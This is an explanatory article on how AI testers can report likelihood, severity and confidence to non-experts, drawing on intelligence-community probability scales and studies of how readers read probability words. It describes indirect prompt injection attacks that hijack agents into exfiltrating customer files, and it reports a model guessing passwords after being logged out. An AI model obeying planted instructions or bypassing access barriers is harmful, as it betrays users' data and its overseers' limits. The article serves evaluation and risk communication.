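# Communicating Graded Confidence in AI Safety Findings to Non-Experts

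## What a reported finding can be more or less sure about

Communicating graded confidence means stating how sure one is of a claim, instead of simply asserting or denying it. Weather forecasters use percentages, and intelligence agencies use official tables of probability words. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face the same task when they report findings to customers, policymakers and the public, most of whom cannot check the work. A *finding* is a reported claim that an AI system has a security vulnerability, a dangerous capability or a misaligned tendency, which is a tendency to act against the wishes of its users or developers.

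Findings often come with a label such as "critical", "low risk" or "high confidence", and each of these labels can mean several things at once. Suppose, for example, that testers hide an instruction on a web page in text that human visitors cannot see. They then ask an AI assistant with access to a company's customer records and email to summarise the page. In 12 of 40 trials, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends a customer's file to an outside address. The testers publish the result as a "critical vulnerability" in which they have "high confidence".

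Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking (an agent is an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account). It works because the developer's instructions and the outside material reach the model as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A careful reader of the invented finding could ask:

- Did the trials happen as described?
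- What is the true rate under test conditions?
- Do those conditions resemble real use?
- How bad would the result be?
- How much could new evidence change the answer?

The testers may be very sure about one of these and have almost no idea about another.

### What happened in the trials

Test records can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. In one set of hacking tasks, the agent was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logs it was credited with a success for crashing the target server instead. The 12 successes could be misleading in a similar way if the scoring program counted every outgoing email, including some with no file attached. To check, someone has to read the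 logs, and ideally a second team repeats the trials.

If all 12 successes are genuine, the observed rate over 40 trials is 30%. Another 40 trials might well have produced 9 successes, or 15. A *confidence interval* is a statistical range for a measured quantity that accounts only for this chance variation, called sampling error. AI testers were late to adopt it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) described error bars as "noticeably absent" from the usual question-and-answer tests of language models.

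The textbook interval takes the observed rate and goes 1.96 standard errors either way. That recipe relies on the central limit theorem, which holds well only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test datasets for which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's method, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for yes/no results. Wilson's method keeps every possible true rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials, with $z = 1.96$, the interval is

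$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 12 successes in 40 attempts, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 18.1% to 45.4% and the textbook formula gives 15.8% to 44.2%, a small difference. The choice of formula matters a great deal when an attack never works. With 0 successes in 40, the textbook interval is 0% to 0%, as if the testers had proved the system safe, while Wilson's is 0% to 8.8%.

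The "95%" means that if many teams ran the same experiment and each computed an interval with the same method, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this particular interval. Bowyer and colleagues point out that this is the definition of a Bayesian interval.

Both recipes also assume that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers wrote four hidden instructions and ran each of them ten times, and one wording worked in ten runs, another in two, and the other two never. The testers would have learned about only four wordings, so 18% to 45% would be far too narrow a range for the next wording an attacker thinks up. The unit of counting made a large difference in a real case. The company Anthropic published browser tests of its Claude models in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system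 card is a document, published with a model, that describes its tests, limits and intended use). Its testers made ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. Against the older Claude Opus 4.8, with extended reasoning on and without added safeguards, 31.5% of the attempts succeeded. But at least one attempt succeeded in 81 of the environments, or 63%, so either figure could be reported as "the success rate".

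### From the test to real use

The interval from 18% to 45% does not show whether the test resembles real use. If the testers ran 4,000 trials and 1,200 succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 28.6% and 31.4%, but a reader would know no more about what happens to customers.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. If an assistant read pages at random from that collection and obeyed 30% of such instructions, it would obey one about 2.4 times per million pages. Sampling error moves that figure between roughly 1.5 and 3.7, but the other assumptions can move it much further. An assistant that opens email from strangers may meet planted text far more often, because an attacker can send it there on purpose. In the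 other direction, a similar sweep by Google, published in April 2026, found that few planted instructions on the public web aimed to steal data. Most were pranks, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI agents away. And when Khodayari and colleagues tried planted instructions on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%.

Tests are often designed to be harsher than real conditions. Anthropic calls its assumptions about the attacker "deliberately permissive" because the attacker is allowed to tune an attack against the same scenarios used in the test and to try many times. For the browser test, it also chose environments where the model was certain to see the attack.

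A test can also understate a risk. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* described an exercise with a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Across five malicious tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is long out of date, but the jump from 11% to 81% is reason for caution about any rate measured with last year's attacks. A reader who knows only "12 of 40" cannot tell whether that figure overstates or understates the rate in real use.

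### Likelihood, severity and analytic confidence

*Likelihood* is the probability that a stated event or condition is real or will occur. The event or condition has to be stated because one finding can involve several likelihoods. In the invented finding, it is close to certain that the flaw exists once someone has verified the 12 successes. The next attempt in the same test has about a 30% chance of succeeding. Nobody knows how likely a given customer is to lose a file this year. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described the same problem with rain forecasts in *Communicating Uncertainty* (2012), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. People have a feeling for what 70% means, but many are unsure whether it refers to the share of the day, the share of the area or the chance of any rain at the weather station.

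*Severity* is how bad the consequences would be if the finding is true and the event happens. The count of 12 would be the same whether the file was a list of business addresses or a medical history. Security teams often rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). CAISI's average of 57% covered tasks ranging from sending a harmless email to copying a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI's staff warned against dismissing the worst tasks just because they succeeded less often.

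Risk combines likelihood and severity. Readers who hear only that experts are worried may guess the likelihood themselves. Fischhoff and his colleagues surveyed experts at a 2005 meeting about bird flu. Most of the public health experts put the chance of efficient spread between humans within three years at around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks the technology experts most likely saw how concerned the health experts were and assumed a high probability. But a 10% chance was enough to justify concern, because the expected death rate among those infected was 15%.

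*Analytic confidence* is how well the evidence and reasoning support a judgement, as distinct from how likely the judged event is. A shuffled pack of cards separates the two neatly. The chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen and the chance of drawing a black card is one in two, and both estimates rest on equally solid ground. The example comes from Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, who split analytic confidence into parts that can vary separately:

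- *Reliability of the evidence* is the extent to which a judgement rests on facts about the case and not on prior assumptions. For the rate in the test, the 40 trials are decent evidence. For the rate among customers they are poor evidence, and the testers' assumptions do most of the work.
- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how far apart informed people could be. When US officials were looking for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA team on the case put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%.
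- *Responsiveness to new information* is how much further work, within the time and money available, would be likely to shift the estimate. A week of trials on the live product, with fresh attacks, could move the 30% a long way.

"High confidence" that the flaw in the invented finding exists is therefore defensible, but there is almost no support for the same confidence that it harms customers.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. According to Fischhoff, weather forecasters are well calibrated, while the foreign policy experts Philip Tetlock studied were generally overconfident. People can also be underconfident. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) describes a dispute over whether national security officials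 claim too much certainty or, from professional caution, too little. Nobody can judge calibration from a single case. If testers say that another team has a 90% chance of reproducing their result and that team fails, the testers may still be well calibrated, because a 90% chance of success allows for failure one time in ten.

### What would confirm or refute a finding

The invented finding concerns a *vulnerability* because an outsider's text makes the system fail its user. If the testers had instead openly asked the assistant to break into a locked database, and it had succeeded, they would report a *capability*. If the assistant had sent the file away without being told to, openly or covertly, they would suspect a *misaligned tendency*.

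One clean, repeatable success is enough to confirm a vulnerability, but that is a low bar. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and every model was hijacked at least once. All of them were vulnerable, so only the rates of successful attack distinguished them. Refuting a vulnerability is much harder. A developer can show that a patch stops the 12 successful attacks, but a fresh set of attacks can succeed far more often, as the jump from 11% to 81% shows.

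A single success also confirms a capability, provided that the model did not cheat. A failure is weaker evidence that the capability is missing, since better prompting or tools might have brought it out. Showing that the capability matters in the world takes separate evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes whether a model is capable from whether it is useful to someone with bad intentions. Studies of usefulness compare people who have the model with people who do not. In one such study, on planning biological attacks, differences in the participants' expertise were more likely to affect the plans than access to a language model was. Anthropic treated capability and usefulness separately when it tested how well a version of Claude Opus 5 with reduced safety training could run fake social media campaigns. The model scored 23.5 and 26 out of 32 in two scenarios,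 but Anthropic still judged that a real campaign would need substantial human direction.

When a finding concerns a misaligned tendency, testers may be sure what happened but unsure what it shows. According to the same system card, an early version of Claude Opus 5 guessed passwords during internal use after it was accidentally logged out of a service. This could have been a disposition to get around barriers or a clumsy attempt to finish a task. To confirm a tendency, testers need to see similar behaviour across varied situations, including ones that do not look like tests. If the behaviour stops as soon as someone clarifies the instructions, the case for a tendency is weaker. A dozen incidents that would be enough to establish a vulnerability may not be enough to establish a tendency.

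### What each audience has to decide

A customer deciding whether to patch the assistant, restrict it or stop using it needs to know the rate in their own set-up. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards switched on, the 31.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, warned in June 2026 that companies building directly on the model through its programming interface get it without the safeguards that protect Anthropic's own products. Two customers could therefore read the same system card and rightly reach opposite decisions.

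When a policymaker chooses between regulating and waiting, the prospect of new evidence can matter more than the current estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast two decisions by American presidents. In 2007 George W. Bush declined to bomb a Syrian reactor, although his analysts were nearly certain of its military purpose. The reactor was years away from producing weapons material, so further study carried little risk. In 2011 Barack Obama approved the raid on Abbottabad on weaker evidence, because his officials had run out of practical ways to learn more and delay gave the target time to leave. Hidden instructions on the web fall somewhere between these cases. Better measurements are easy to get, but waiting is risky because the problem is growing: Google counted 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

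Members of the public mostly have to decide whom to believe. VentureBeat reported that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time "before safeguards engaged". A month later, Anthropic reported that no attack in its browser test had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with safeguards on. Both statements are accurate, but they concern different models under different conditions. A reader who remembers only "hijacked" and "no attack succeeded" is likely to conclude that one of the sources is lying.

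## Probability words and confidence levels in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts had to communicate graded confidence long before AI testers did. They write about secretive governments for presidents and ministers who cannot check the sources. American and British agencies now express likelihood with *estimative language*, a fixed set of probability words each tied to a numerical range, and express analytic confidence with a separate label of high, moderate or low. The agencies have argued for decades about what the words mean, and the confidence labels have caused most of the problems. AI companies use similar words in their risk reports.

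### Sherman Kent's table

In March 1951 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of whether the Soviet Union's allies would invade Yugoslavia. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20.

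Kent told the story in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a 1964 article for the CIA's in-house journal. He began with an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer can measure the runway, so its length is a fact. When he says the site is "almost certainly" a military airfield, he is making a judgement, and the evidence might make him 90% sure of it. Perhaps nobody knows whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. Judgements of the last two kinds need odds, and Kent wanted analysts to express those odds in a small, agreed vocabulary.

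Sherman Kent first listed eleven phrases and attached a number to each. He gave this up because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and readers would not have inferred them from the words. He then started from the numbers and defined five bands of probability. He reserved "possible" for important things whose odds nobody could estimate, and he forbade any adjective in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". David Wark's survey of analysts and policy staff, published in the same issue of the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* as Kent's essay, found no consensus on what that phrase meant.

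Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought he was giving language a false precision. Kent dropped the idea of printing his table in every estimate and instead kept urging his colleagues to follow it.

### The American and British scales

Half a century later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, made such a table compulsory. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), has seven probability bands and two sets of words for them. Britain has a "probability yardstick", which Defence Intelligence devised in the early 2000s. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets standards for British analysts, sets out the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

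| ICD 203 range | ICD 203 words | UK yardstick | Kent's 1964 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | remote chance (above 0 to about 5%) | almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | highly unlikely (10–20%) | no term |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | unlikely (25–35%) | probably not (20–40%) |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | realistic possibility (40% to just under 50%) | chances about even (40–60%) |
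| 55–80% | likely; probable | likely or probable (55–75%) | probable (63–87%) |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | highly likely (80–90%) | no term |
| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | almost certain (95% to just under 100%) | almost certain (87–99%) |

The modern American and British scales are similar but not interchangeable. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the British term is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. The British bands also have gaps between them. An analyst who thinks the probability is 37% has to choose either "unlikely" or "realistic possibility", and no term covers exactly 50%. The gaps are deliberate because, according to Defence Intelligence's *Communicating probability* (2023), a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

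A probability word can hide a significant risk. In the invented finding about the hijacked assistant, the next attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, which is "unlikely" on both scales. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten of them has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, which is "almost certain" on both. Kent saw part of this problem when he noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet "improbable" will probably strike the reader as far more dismissive than the analyst intended.

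These scales are worst at conveying small probabilities. The lowest American band stops at 1%, and the lowest British band runs from 5% down to almost zero. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012) that throughout the Cold War, American analysts described a Soviet attack as unlikely in their estimates without saying how unlikely. A risk of 1% a year would have justified very different policies from a risk of 0.01%. They reviewed 379 declassified estimates from 1964 to 1994 and found numerical odds of any kind in only 16.

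### What the confidence levels rest on

ICD 203 allows analysts to base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their own understanding of the topic. It does not define the levels. For definitions, readers have had to rely on a text box that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, began including in them in 2005. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, reprints it:

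- *High confidence* generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- *Moderate confidence* means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for the top level.
- *Low confidence* means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

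British analysts choose among the same three levels using three criteria: the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from. Complexity and volatility matter for forecasts. For example, excellent evidence about an army's position today may support only moderate confidence about where it will be in a month.

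ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse or combine the two. A hurried reader of "we assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". A reader of "we have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" may think the analyst means slightly less than "likely". Kent had already calculated the effect of a similar phrase, "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75% and the reader multiplies them, the chance drops to 56%, which no analyst who uses the phrase intends. With two sentences, the writer can say "An attack is unlikely" and then "We have high confidence in this judgement, because", which has to be followed by the reasons.

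### How the agencies arrived at the rule

Researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, traced the rule's origins in a short paper that they finished in 2019 and the government released in 2024. They describe decades of reform in which guidance usually came after something had gone wrong.

In an early experiment, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) used both scales together. Senior Pentagon officials in the mid-1970s were tired of phrases like "it is believed", and Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became head of the DIA in 1976, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In January 1976 the DIA began printing a percentage and a letter beside judgements in some of its reports. The percentage gave the probability that the judgement was valid, and the letter, from A to C, gave the analyst's confidence in the source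 material.

According to Marchio, the DIA then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. The 17% response rate makes the survey poor evidence about readers in general, but the DIA acted on it. From July 1976 it gave percentages for all major judgements in one series of reports and dropped the letters.

The DIA's percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably a couple of years longer, before fading out, apparently because the officials who had pushed for them left. Some analysts had also warned that a percentage made a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote such reports at the time, blamed poor training and the failure to track how often the judgements proved right. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the percentages were well calibrated.

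Intelligence estimates later returned to using confidence levels, but without percentages. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction attached confidence levels to its main judgements but never explained what they meant. Its central claim was "We judge that Iraq has continued its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this sentence gives no likelihood. Policymakers already knew how bad an Iraqi bomb would be, but they didn't know the odds that Iraq was building one, and the estimate left them free to supply their own. It gave forty-two paragraphs to support for the claim and a two-paragraph text box to the main dissent.

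In 2004 Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly, and the first version of ICD 203, in 2007, required a level of confidence without defining one. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme included the council's text box of definitions, but careful readers still disagreed about whether "confidence" meant probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser counted 19 places in the key judgements where "confidence" was used in place of probability. When the estimate gave "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme, they could not tell whether the chance of a restart was nearer 20% or 60%. A commentator in Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* insisted that "confidence" there could not mean likelihood, since the estimate set out a separate vocabulary for that.

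Senior officials complained as well. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued guidance defining likelihood as the chance that an event will occur and confidence as mainly how much analysts trust their sources. He ordered analysts to state the two separately in the council's reports and the president's daily briefing, and ICD 203 extended the rule to all the agencies in 2015. According to the National Intelligence University researchers, the confusion continued. Agencies were still issuing new notes about it in late 2018.

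The researchers set out four options for the agencies. They could *reinforce* confidence levels by writing one clear definition for everyone and testing it before adopting it, which might also stop analysts from defaulting to "moderate". They could *refine* the levels by reworking the underlying concept, which came from statistics but lost its formulas when analysts applied it to qualitative judgements. They could *replace* the levels with something else, or *do nothing*. The researchers asked their readers to choose, but doubted that better guidance would be enough because they suspected the concept itself was flawed.

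### Can likelihood and confidence come apart?

They suspect this because, they argue, the two scales are "separate but not separable". Whatever makes analysts think an event more likely, such as good sources and sound reasoning, also makes them more confident in saying so. In an example with two imaginary countries, the researchers find it sensible to say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but nonsensical to say with low confidence that "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow".

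The example is persuasive because invasions are rare. Suppose a country like Sylvania invades its neighbour on one day in 10,000. To put the chance of an invasion tomorrow at 95%, analysts would need evidence about 190,000 times as likely to turn up before an invasion as on an ordinary day. Analysts with evidence that strong should not have low confidence.

But analysts need no special evidence to predict the opposite. They could write, "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have low confidence in this judgement, because we have no sources in Sylvania." This sounds odd but makes sense. The near-certainty comes from the base rate, meaning how often invasions happen in general, and the confidence level describes how little the analysts know about this case.

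AI testing produces such cases too. Suppose a company releases a new assistant that no outsider has tested. Since attackers hijacked every model in the US government's red-teaming competition, a tester can say that determined attackers could almost certainly hijack this one at least once. Under the council's definitions, the tester could report high confidence on the grounds that the nature of the question allows a solid judgement, or low confidence on the grounds that there is no information about this particular assistant.

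The paper's example shows a problem with the definition of "confidence" more than a link between confidence and likelihood. If confidence means how well all the evidence and reasoning support a judgement, the base rate counts as evidence, and the tester's confidence should be fairly high. If it means how much the analyst knows about the particular case, "almost certainly, with low confidence" is a reasonable statement. Writers can use either meaning if they explain which one they intend.

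A probability near the middle of the range can more easily come with either high or low confidence. In 2012 Friedman and Zeckhauser imagined analysts asked whether Bashar al-Assad would lose power in Syria that year. One group might have plenty of good evidence on both sides, and another might have very little evidence at all. Both could honestly answer "about even". A new report would barely change the first group's estimate, but it could completely change the second group's.

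### Combining the estimates on bin Laden

The CIA team leader put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound at 95%, and the deputy director put it at 60%. Most of President Obama's other advisers seem to have been near 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. The low figure came from a "red team" whose job was to argue against the case. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and he settled on fifty-fifty.

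Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that he had no need to be confused, because a spread of probabilities for a yes-or-no question always implies a single one. They explain this with urns of marbles. Take three urns of 100 marbles, with 40, 60 and 95 red ones. A player picks an urn without knowing which is which, draws one marble and wins if it is red. The chance of winning is

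$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.60) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.95) = 0.65$$

Tipping all the marbles into one large urn would leave 195 red ones out of 300, which is the same 65%. A player who would pay less to draw from the three urns than from an urn known to hold 65% red is treating the urn with the fewest red marbles as more likely than the others, although nothing in the game makes it more likely. An adviser who finds 40%, 60% and 95% equally believable is in the same position and should act as if the chance were 65%. If 80% is added to the list, the average is 69%.

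Estimates need not count equally. If estimate $p_i$ has weight $w_i$ and the weights add up to one, the combined probability is $\sum w_i p_i$. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the red team's figure less weight because its members had orders to be sceptical. The team leader may have been too close to the hunt. Giving the 40% and the 95% half the weight of the 60% produces 64%, almost the same as before. One way to get Obama's fifty-fifty is to average only the 40% and the 60%.

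Averaging works only when everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and goes up to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and goes up to 40%. The average is 35%, but anyone who knew both facts should go higher than either analyst. How much higher depends on how far the two facts overlap. If they are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies their effects. The starting odds are 1 to 19, the imports multiply them by about 8.1 and the exercises by about 12.7, giving about 5.4 to 1, or 84%. Two teams that have tested an AI system in different ways should therefore share their results before anyone averages their conclusions.

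### Confidence as room for movement

If one number is enough to express likelihood, analysts have to use confidence levels to express something else. Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed in 2013 that confidence levels should express only responsiveness, meaning how much an estimate could change within a stated period. They give three versions of what Obama might have heard in April 2011, each starting from an estimate of 70%.

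| What analysts expect within a month | Possible estimates at the end of the month |
|---|---|
| Nothing new to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, each equally likely |
| Some useful evidence | 0% (a 5% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 80% (a 75% chance) |
| Possibly decisive evidence | 0% (a 15% chance), 100% (a 35% chance) or still 70% (a 50% chance) |

In every row, the possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average 70%, because analysts who expected their estimate to rise should have raised it already. But the right decision differs between rows. Waiting is pointless if there is nothing left to learn, while in the last row a month's delay has an even chance of settling the question.

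Obama would not have learned any of this from the phrase "low confidence." If he had heard it and waited for better evidence, he might not have gotten any, because his officials had nearly run out of ways to learn more.

The averaging rule also partly supports the National Intelligence University researchers' point. If an estimate is $p$, the chance that new evidence will lower it to $q$ or below cannot exceed $(1-p)/(1-q)$. The chance of a fall to 50% or below can be as high as 60% for an estimate of 70%, but at most 10% for an estimate of 95%. So if low confidence means that the estimate is likely to change a lot, "almost certainly, with low confidence" is close to a contradiction.

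Current guidance partly matches the proposal. Under ICD 203, analysts should identify, where appropriate, indicators that would change their uncertainty, and under PHIA's (2025) common standards they should also identify collection opportunities. In British guidance, a confidence rating may even explain how susceptible a judgement is to change. But the judgement that bin Laden was in the house could have changed either because he moved or because analysts learned more about who was there, and responsiveness covers only the second kind of change.

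### Objections to a single number

The oldest objection to using numbers, raised by the DIA's analysts, is that numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them. This is also the official British reason for using words. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that a word from a seven-band scale is simply a vaguer number, and that analysts would never accept a rule limiting them to seven percentages. They argue that if the evidence is thin, analysts should say so separately. Their logic seems right, but whether busy readers take in both the probability and the note about the evidence is a question for experiments.

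Most people would rather bet on an urn with exactly 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever color they have to bet on. Treated as beliefs about the unknown urn, these preferences imply that red and black each have less than an even chance, which is impossible. Friedman and Zeckhauser conclude that caution about unknown odds should affect the decision, where a president can weigh how bad a failed raid would be, but not the probability estimate.

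Averaging estimates also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In a group of three, a member who thinks the probability is 70% but reports 95% raises the average by about eight percentage points. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that no procedure removes this temptation, though colleagues can give less weight to someone who has a stake in the answer.

Under the proposal about confidence, a reader told only that an estimate is "unlikely to change" may mistake a guess for a well-founded judgement, because an estimate can be hard to move either when the evidence is already plentiful or when no more can be obtained. Friedman and Zeckhauser's later three-part account of confidence avoids this problem by listing reliability separately from responsiveness. It also restores the range of reasonable opinion, which they had told analysts to average away in their earlier article.

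Reducing a spread to one number works for a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a man is in a house, but it can be seriously misleading for a rate. Suppose one attack on an AI assistant is known to succeed 30% of the time. Another either never works or works 60% of the time, and the testers think the two cases are equally likely. Each attack has a 30% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. Over ten attempts, the first has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, and the second has a 50% chance.

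## How readers interpret probability words and confidence labels

A table of probability words helps only if readers give the words roughly the meanings in the table. Psychologists have tested this mainly with sentences from climate and intelligence reports. None of the experiments described here used findings about AI systems, but AI companies use many of the same words. There is much less evidence on confidence labels than on probability words.

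### The climate panel's words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, has its own scale for probability words. In its 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The ranges are nested, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

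Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how readers interpret probability words in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students, to read 13 sentences from the IPCC report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors meant and the lowest and highest values they could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another could click a button to open the official table of probability ranges. The rest saw a numerical range next to each probability word, either the official range or a narrower one inside it.

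When the text gave no numbers, the volunteers' median estimate was 86% for "very likely" and 67% for "likely". A quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. The median for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the top of the official range for "very unlikely". When volunteers could open the table of official ranges, 19% of the ranges they gave lay wholly within the official ones, only slightly more than the 13% when they had no guidance.

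The study's design may have made readers look slightly worse at interpreting these terms than they are. An official range at the very bottom of the scale leaves little room to guess too low, so careless answers nearly always land too close to the middle. The researchers also rewrote four sentences to get enough uses of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which produced some awkward double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But the double negatives probably don't explain the result for "very unlikely", because only one of the three sentences with that term had been rewritten, and volunteers' answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term.

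Budescu and collaborators in 24 countries later repeated the test in 17 languages with more than 11,000 volunteers. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, a small minority put "very likely" above 90%, and most put it around 70%. Readers everywhere interpreted the extreme terms as closer to 50% than intended, so a near-certain harm sounds less certain and a remote one sounds more probable. If a tester writes "very unlikely" to mean 2%, readers could take it to mean 20% or 30%.

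### A number beside the word

In the Illinois experiment, putting a number in the sentence worked better than putting it in a table that readers had to click a button to see. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and the median estimate for "very unlikely" fell from 33% to 17%. Volunteers who saw a narrower range also gave narrower ranges, so they were paying attention to how precise the numbers were.

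Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar test with American intelligence reports in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Their 924 online volunteers, just over half of them in Australia, read eight sentences containing terms from the ODNI's scale. One group had no guidance, and another had a link to the full table. A third group could see a term's numerical range by hovering over it, and the last group read the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

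The table below gives the percentage of best estimates that fell inside the official range in this experiment and in two of Budescu's.

| Experiment | No guidance | Table available | Range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu's later American study, IPCC terms | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| Budescu's 24-country study, IPCC terms | not tested | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues, ODNI terms | 59% | 64% | 82% |

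Hovering did about as well as the linked table, at 65%. Linked tables help so little partly because people often don't open them. Only 47% of the volunteers who had the link used it, and those volunteers used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. In the 24-country study, readers opened the table about one time in eight.

The figures in the bottom row are much higher partly because of the scale used. Someone who interprets "very likely" as 85% is within the ODNI's range of 80% to 95% but outside the IPCC's.

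Wintle and colleagues also measured how far each volunteer's range overlapped the official one, dividing the width of the overlap by the total width the two ranges covered. The average was 32% with no guidance, 39% with the linked table and 66% with brackets. Volunteers who had opened the table at least once averaged 44%, so failure to open it explains only part of the gap between the table and the brackets. A narrow range can score low on this measure even if it falls entirely within the official one. For example, a volunteer who says "likely" means 60% to 70% scores only 40% against the official 55% to 80%.

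Even when readers had the range printed in front of them, 18% of their best estimates fell outside it in Wintle's experiment, and 60% did in the 24-country study. Some readers may be uncomfortable with numbers, since those who did better on a short numeracy test kept closer to the ODNI's scale. Prior beliefs also seem to matter for climate sentences. In the later IPCC studies, people's estimates varied with their ideology and views on climate change. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence sentences.

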